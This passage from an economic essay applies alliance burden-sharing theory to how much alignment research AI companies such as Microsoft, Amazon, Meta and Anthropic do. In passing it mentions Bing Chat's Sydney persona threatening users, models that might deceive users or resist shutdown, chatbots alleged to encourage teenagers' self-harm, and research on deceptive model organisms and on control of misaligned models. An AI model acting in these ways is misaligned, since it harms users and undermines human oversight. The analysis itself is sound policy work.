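Microsoft did some relevant work before the change, including spotlighting and TaskTracker. Afterwards it added loss of control to its governance framework, began funding university laboratories and drafted its code of conduct. In November it was the first company to answer a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Faisal explains that Pachocki wanted laboratories to report how well their models predict text and to agree on limits they wouldn't pass until safety monitoring had caught up. Publishing these results helps other companies, but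 it also advertises a good model.

This is a real increase in activity, but little of it is alignment research. The superintelligence team may need more time. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would take several years to reach the path he wanted. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, who now leads the team, also calls AI self-sufficiency a long-term mission.

Amazon could serve as a comparison. It faces many of the same laws as Microsoft, but it had no contract that first barred it from training large models and later allowed it. If Microsoft's alignment research grows faster than Amazon's from late 2025 onward, the law alone can't explain the difference. So far Microsoft has added loss of control to its framework and Amazon hasn't, which slightly supports the stake view. The test is unfinished because nobody appears to have counted the two companies' alignment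 papers before and after Microsoft's contract changed.

Anthropic's early years are hard to explain if stake is measured in money. By the end of 2024 it had published far more extreme-risk research than Meta, though it had much less to lose financially than it has now. Its founders evidently valued the research for other reasons. Olson and Zeckhauser's idea of stake allows for this, since it includes ideology. But if ideology counts as stake, a company's position at the frontier may explain much less than it appears to.

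### What rich companies have to lose

The reversed example also assumed that the rich company's stake was 4, which may be too low. Suppose the stakes of 4 and 10 cover only the damage that each company's own models might do to it. A catastrophe caused by any laboratory could destroy much else, and a company 50 times as rich has 50 times as much to lose. Let protection against this shared danger add x to the poor company's stake and 50x to the rich company's. The stakes are then 10 + x and 4 + 50x, so the rich company's is larger whenever x is more than 6/49, or about 0.12.

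If x is 0.13, the shared danger raises the poor company's stake by only 1.3 percent, to 10.13, but the rich company's stake is now 10.5, so the rich company pays for everything. The richest companies therefore have small stakes only if they give almost no weight to a disaster that starts elsewhere.

They may give it almost no weight, because their executives think such a disaster very unlikely or doubt that research would prevent it. The model uses the value a company actually places on research, so even unjustified disbelief lowers its stake. But then Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would fit the prediction partly because of what their leaders believe, and not only because they are far from the frontier.

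Companies that supply other developers' models also have a lot to lose. Microsoft valued its share of OpenAI at about $135 billion in October 2025 and had put OpenAI's models into products used by businesses around the world. At that point, its contract with OpenAI had only just stopped restricting Microsoft's own work. Amazon rents out Anthropic's models and owns a seventh of the company. If one of these models deceived its users or leaked their data on a large scale, both the supplier and the laboratory that trained the model would lose customers.

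Defenders of the stake view can answer that the laboratory still has more to lose. Amazon would bear about a seventh of any fall in Anthropic's value, and the other owners would bear the rest. In the simple model, the member with the smaller stake contributes nothing, even if that stake is substantial. This reply is fair for Amazon's investment but weaker for Microsoft's products, because a business whose files Copilot had deleted would blame Microsoft and might not know or care who had trained the model.

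NATO provides another reason for doubt. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that the European members were much nearer the front line than the United States and less able to defend themselves alone. Yet they all spent smaller shares of their income on defense than the United States did, even West Germany, which bordered the Soviet bloc. Wealth evidently mattered more than closeness to the danger. Supporters of the theory who excuse Meta because it is far from the frontier have to explain why the United States spent a larger share despite being far from the front line.

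They could say that a Soviet attack threatened American interests wherever it began, whereas an alignment failure mostly hurts the company that built the model. That may be true of ordinary failures, but it is much less plausible for the catastrophes that make people worry about alignment.

Llama is the hardest case for this argument, because in 2023 and 2024 Meta trained some of the best open models in the world but published little extreme-risk research. A defender might reply that the best open models were still behind the best closed ones, or that Meta gave Llama away and so had little revenue at risk. Both replies are reasonable, but the first measures stake by capability and the second by revenue, and a defender who can choose the measure after seeing the publications can explain almost any result. xAI poses a similar problem, because it was founded to build frontier models but published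 nothing that the Institute counted.

### Measuring stake independently

Testing the claim requires a measure of stake that doesn't depend on how much research a company publishes. Olson and Zeckhauser used national income, which was crude but measured separately from defense spending, so the data could have contradicted their prediction.

Capability scores are an easy measure to use for AI companies, and anyone can repeat the calculation above each year. The scores should predate the research they are meant to explain. But a score doesn't show how much money depends on a model. Gross profit from a company's own models would be closer to what the theory requires, but the richest companies often combine it with other income in their accounts, and it leaves out harm that starts elsewhere.

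Share prices could capture more of a company's stake. A researcher would first list serious AI accidents and government orders to withdraw a model, without looking at anyone's publications. For each event, the researcher would compare the change in a company's share price with that of the wider market over the next few days and convert the difference into dollars. A company that typically lost $50 billion would have a larger stake than one that lost $5 billion, however rich either was. The figure would reflect the company's exposure through its own models, the models it resells and its shares in other laboratories, as well as part of any danger to the whole economy.

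This measure has faults too. A company might gain customers after a rival's accident, and its share price might rise, even though the accident made the world more dangerous. Share prices also reflect what shareholders believe, but managers choose the research budget. Anthropic has had a public share price only since November 2026, so its record is very short.

The stake view could be tested even with an imperfect measure of stake. If Microsoft's models reach the top of the index and its profits come to depend on them, its spending on alignment research should rise by more than Amazon's, allowing about two years for new projects to produce results. If that spending hardly changes, too little stake in this sense wasn't what had held Microsoft back. The view also implies that Anthropic should cut its alignment research if it falls well behind.

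## The case that the prediction does not apply to safety research

Anthropic might keep doing alignment research even if it fell well behind, because the research brings it benefits that no rival shares. Safer models are easier to sell, published work attracts recruits, and the founders started the company partly to do this research. Both of the earlier readings assume that the main reward for safety research is a safer world, and people who emphasize these private benefits reject that assumption. If the main reward goes to whoever does the research, the amount a company does needn't depend on its wealth or on its stake in preventing a disaster. Meta's short list of publications would then be unsurprising if Meta had little to gain from doing the research itself.

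### Colonies and all-out war

Olson and Zeckhauser give the example of Portugal, which mobilized forces to suppress the independence movement in Angola. This national aim had nothing to do with NATO, though the extra troops may also have strengthened the alliance. It helps explain why Portugal, despite its small economy, had the second-highest defense share on their list. Fifty years later, Zeckhauser still used Portugal's colonies to illustrate how private benefits motivate countries.

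Private benefits raise total spending on a shared good as well as changing who pays for it. An ally that builds up its army partly because it distrusts the others also adds to the common defense. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore conclude that a quarrelsome alliance can have larger forces than a harmonious one. Rivalry among AI companies could similarly increase safety research. If OpenAI and Anthropic each want a reputation as the safest laboratory, both may publish research that neither would have funded just to reduce the common danger.

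Extreme danger can also stop members from free-riding. Suppose a company would buy 10 units of research on its own. A rival then supplies 4 for free, and the company spends a fraction m of this windfall on more research. It now buys 10 − 4(1 − m) units itself. If m is a quarter, the company cuts its purchase to 7, but if m is 1, it keeps buying 10 and the total rises to 14. Olson and Zeckhauser think m comes close to 1 for defense in all-out war. American help to Britain grew from 1941 to 1944, but Britain kept up its own war effort or even increased it.

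If companies saw misalignment as an emergency of this kind, none would cut back because another was already doing the work. That might explain why Anthropic publishes so much when Google does too. But it makes Meta, Microsoft and Amazon harder to excuse. Each would do about as much as it would do alone, and all three can afford far more than Anthropic could for most of its history. Suleyman has called the control of superintelligence an urgent challenge for humanity, yet the research Microsoft reports doesn't resemble a wartime effort. Either the companies' leaders think the danger is smaller than that, or they doubt that more research would reduce it.

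### Joint products

Later economists turned the Portuguese exception into a general theory. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, describe defense spending as producing several benefits at once, which they call joint products. A nuclear missile that deters an attack on one ally can deter attacks on all of them. Soldiers who guard one stretch of border can't guard another, so they protect some allies more than others. British operations against terrorism in Northern Ireland mostly helped Britain. The larger the share of benefits that a member can get only from its own forces, the less it can rely on its allies' spending.

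In the notation of the earlier examples, a company now buys research until

a/Q + b/q = c

where q is the research it does itself, Q is the total from all companies, and c is the cost of another unit. The term a/Q is what another unit is worth to the company no matter who does it. The term b/q is what the company gains only by doing the unit itself. If b is zero for everyone, we are back to the simple model in which the member with the larger stake pays for everything.

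Suppose company A has a stake of 10 and company B a stake of 4, as before, and each unit costs 1. But now A's b is 2.5 and B's is 12, perhaps because B sells models and A sells advertising. The companies settle at a total of 20 units, 5 from A and 15 from B. Another unit is then worth 10/20 + 2.5/5 = 1 to A and 4/20 + 12/15 = 1 to B, equal to its cost. B now does three quarters of the research, although A still has the larger stake in the shared benefit.

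Sandler and Murdoch use this theory to explain a change in NATO. Until 1967 the alliance relied on the threat of a devastating American nuclear response, which protected every member. It then adopted flexible response, a strategy of meeting an attack with proportionate force and escalating only if necessary. An ally that neglected its conventional forces could now draw an attack, so each ally had more reason to maintain its own.

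The link between economic size and defense burden weakened, as the theory predicts. Studies of 1950 to 1966 all found that larger economies spent significantly larger shares of their income on defense. Studies of later years mostly found no significant link, except in 1973. Sandler and Murdoch's own tests found none in any year from 1988 to 1999.

Sandler and Murdoch also compared each ally's share of NATO's defense spending with its share of the benefits, which they estimated by averaging its shares of NATO's income, population and exposed borders. In 1990 the Netherlands paid 1.47 percent of the spending and received 1.54 percent of the estimated benefits, while France paid 8.45 percent and received 6.39 percent. The two sets of shares did not differ significantly in the 1990s. This is only weak evidence that payments matched benefits, because a test on about 15 countries can easily miss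 a difference and nobody knows how much each ally valued its borders. Sandler and Murdoch themselves expected the large allies' extra burden to return as NATO took on more peacekeeping, which benefits countries whether or not they contribute.

Sandler and Hartley (2001), in *Economics of alliances*, reviewed this literature and linked burden sharing to strategy, weapons technology, perceived threats and membership. So even for NATO, the prediction that large members pay most holds only under some conditions.

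A company's protection of its own products is the closest AI equivalent to conventional forces. A filter on Google's servers does not protect Meta's users, and criminals can move to whichever chatbot has the weakest safeguards. Joint-product theory therefore predicts that each company will do a good deal of work on misuse and security, as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all do. A published method for supervising very capable models is more like the nuclear deterrent, because every developer can use it. The theory gives no reason to expect the original prediction to fail for that kind of research.

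### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

How much alignment research resembles the deterrent depends on what a company gains by doing it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* considers three incentives: a better reputation with customers and recruits, compliance with regulation, and more useful models.

Researchers developed training from human feedback as a safety technique, but a company with no interest in alignment would still want it. A language model without such training tends to continue a text rather than respond to it, so a question about removing a stain might produce more questions about stains. After the training, the model tends to do what the user wants, which made chatbots much more useful and therefore much easier to sell. The training also reduces offensive answers, which protects a company's reputation, and makes the model less likely to produce hate speech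 or criminal advice that a law might prohibit.

Other safety research brings companies less commercial benefit. The table shows how many papers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in five areas from January 2022 to July 2024, along with some of the incentives that *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* identifies.

| Research | Papers | What the company gains | What discourages it |
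|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful models | The more speculative methods need years of work |
| Interpretability | 19 | Technical recruits; possible help with rules on explaining decisions | Customers rarely notice it |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Access to high-stakes markets, such as surgical robots | It can reduce peak performance |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Very little | It could alarm the public, prompt regulation and increase legal liability |
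| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | The option of using a model it doesn't fully trust | It implies that the company's own models may have bad intentions |

The pattern fits the incentives well, but the same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so they could have found reasons for any pattern they saw. The counts also leave out Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, so they can't show whether the incentives explain differences between those companies and the leading publishers.

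Research on model organisms is the hardest to explain by commercial incentives alone. A company that deliberately trains a deceptive model learns little about improving its products, and it creates evidence that they might be unsafe, which could help someone sue it for negligence. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* predicted that this work would remain unattractive to companies, but noted that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered it and might continue anyway. Anthropic also wrote most of the interpretability papers, possibly because of its own values and history. If commercial incentives explained everything, OpenAI and Google should have done about as much, because their incentives are similar.

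Companies can have too little incentive to prevent even ordinary faults. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot could give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The provider's safety work benefits all the agencies, but it receives only part of that benefit through its fees, so it may invest too little. Microsoft is in the agencies' position when it builds Copilot on OpenAI's models, and it invests heavily in the safety of the finished product.

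Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes by design, and companies' incentives to prevent them are probably weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are delayed, spread across many people or hard to trace. If a misaligned system caused a disaster, most of the victims might not be customers of the company that built it.

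### Advertising, software and retail

These incentives may be weaker still for companies that earn most of their money in other ways. A business that pays Anthropic for a model can leave if the model misbehaves, but Meta's advertisers pay for people's attention, and few are likely to care whether its assistant would accept being shut down. The pursuit of attention can even conflict with safety. Strauss and colleagues point to lawsuits accusing Character.ai of designing addictive chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. They write that Meta later allowed explicit romantic role-play with its own bots despite this warning.

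Microsoft's and Amazon's business customers care whether they can trust the finished product. Access controls, filters and human approval can often provide that trust without any progress on aligning very capable models. Amazon's shoppers have even less reason to ask how the company trains its models.

However, a company can have a strong incentive to make AI safer even if AI is a small part of its business. An extra $1 billion of profit from safer models would be worth as much to Amazon as to Anthropic, though Amazon's executives might give it less attention. A scandal can also damage more business at a large company. When Microsoft launched Bing Chat in 2023, the chatbot adopted an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* cites this as damage to Microsoft's reputation that a more robust system would have avoided. The episode gave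 Microsoft an early commercial reason to study why models misbehave, so weak incentives are a better explanation for Meta than for Microsoft.

### Mission and hiring

A company's safety research may depend more on its founders' motives than on the source of its revenue. Anthropic led the count of extreme-risk publications though it was far smaller than any of the three companies, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI also began with concerns about large-scale risks from AI. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* left companies' values out of its analysis because it was unclear how they would affect the choice of research topics, and because they might weaken as more money came to depend on AI.

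A company's size could also shape its beliefs. Olson and Zeckhauser suggest that small countries tend toward neutrality because their sacrifices hardly affect the outcome, while large countries stress the urgency of a struggle they can influence. AI companies, if size is measured by wealth, have often done the reverse. Anthropic stressed the danger when it was small, while Meta, already very large, said in its 2025 framework that it wanted to avoid dwelling on theoretical risks. So Anthropic's mission doesn't look like a mere rationalization of its size.

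It is less clear that a mission falls outside the theory. Founders who want a safer world have a large stake in a public good, so the theory predicts that they will do less when others do more. If they want their own company to do the research, they get a private benefit from it and should be expected to carry on regardless. By the Future of Life Institute's count, the combined output of Google DeepMind and OpenAI rose from 15 publications in 2023 to 23 in 2024, then fell to 18 in 2025. Anthropic's rose from 7 to 11 to 20 over the same years. Anthropic published more whether its rivals were publishing more or less, which suggests that it wasn't reacting much to them. But the counts cover only three years, Anthropic was growing fast during them, and papers take months to write.

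Hiring could preserve an early difference in mission between companies. People who care about alignment may prefer to work with others who do, and their papers then attract more recruits. There seems to be no public survey of why safety researchers choose one employer over another, so the evidence is mostly individual careers. The best-known example is Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. After OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, he announced that he would continue his research at Anthropic. OpenAI's publications fell from 12 to 9 the following year, while Anthropic's nearly doubled. Leike's move can't account for all of that change, but it shows that a researcher with a choice of employers may go where he expects to be able to do the work.

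If researchers who care about alignment accept lower pay or work harder at a company they believe in, the same research costs that company less. Suppose a small company has a stake of 6 and can do a unit of research for 0.5, while a rich one has a stake of 10 and pays 1. With no other private benefits, the small company wants 12 units and the rich one only 10, so the small company does all the research. Olson and Zeckhauser thought differences in cost would rarely upset their prediction, partly because they saw no reason for costs to vary systematically with how much a country valued defense. In AI, costs may well vary with how much a company values alignment, because researchers who care about it seek out employers who do too.

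Still, difficulty in hiring doesn't stop a company from paying researchers who work elsewhere, as Microsoft does with its university grants.

### Laws that depend on size

A law could give every large company a private reason to do safety research. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both place their main duties on companies that develop advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

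The revenue threshold protects startups but does little to make the richest companies contribute more than Anthropic, because a company has the same basic duties whether its revenue is $1 billion or $500 billion. The penalties are also small for the richest companies. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.001 percent of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026.

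Neither law requires a minimum amount of research. They require companies to produce documents, and the Future of Life Institute found that the companies' new safety frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. Consistent with this, Meta published a longer framework and several safety reports in 2026, but the Institute had counted only three research publications from the company by May.

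The laws may still lead to some research, because a company that promises to test for a danger needs a test. Microsoft, for example, is still working out how to test for loss of control. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* warns that companies that design their own tests have an incentive to make them too easy. A rule that required particular results would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level increases investment, though a strict one reduces profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Regulators would first need a reliable way to measure alignment, which is an unsolved research problem.

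### Who does the research and who pays

Private benefits are a poor explanation for research that helps a company's rivals as much as the company itself. A company can profit from improving its chatbot even if nobody else learns how the improvement works. If it publishes the method, it loses that advantage and keeps only the credit. Credit helps attract staff and customers, but a company could earn it with any impressive discovery. The desire for credit doesn't explain why Anthropic published work on deceptive models that might alarm its customers.

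Joint-product theory also gives rich companies a reason to pay. In the example where A does 5 units and B does 15, a 16th unit from B would cost 1 and be worth about 0.97 to B and 0.49 to A. If A contributed 0.03, B would break even on the extra unit and A would still gain about 0.46. The two companies together do best at 28.5 units, with A still doing about 5 and B about 24. It therefore makes sense for B to do the extra research and for A to help fund it, provided that B doesn't use the money to replace its own spending.

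Specialization is therefore a good reason for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to leave much alignment research to others, but not to avoid paying for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a way to make companies share the cost. The law could require developers to buy insurance from an insurer they jointly own. That insurer would have reason to fund research that reduced claims against all of them. Developers with riskier models would presumably pay higher premiums, whether or not they did any research themselves.
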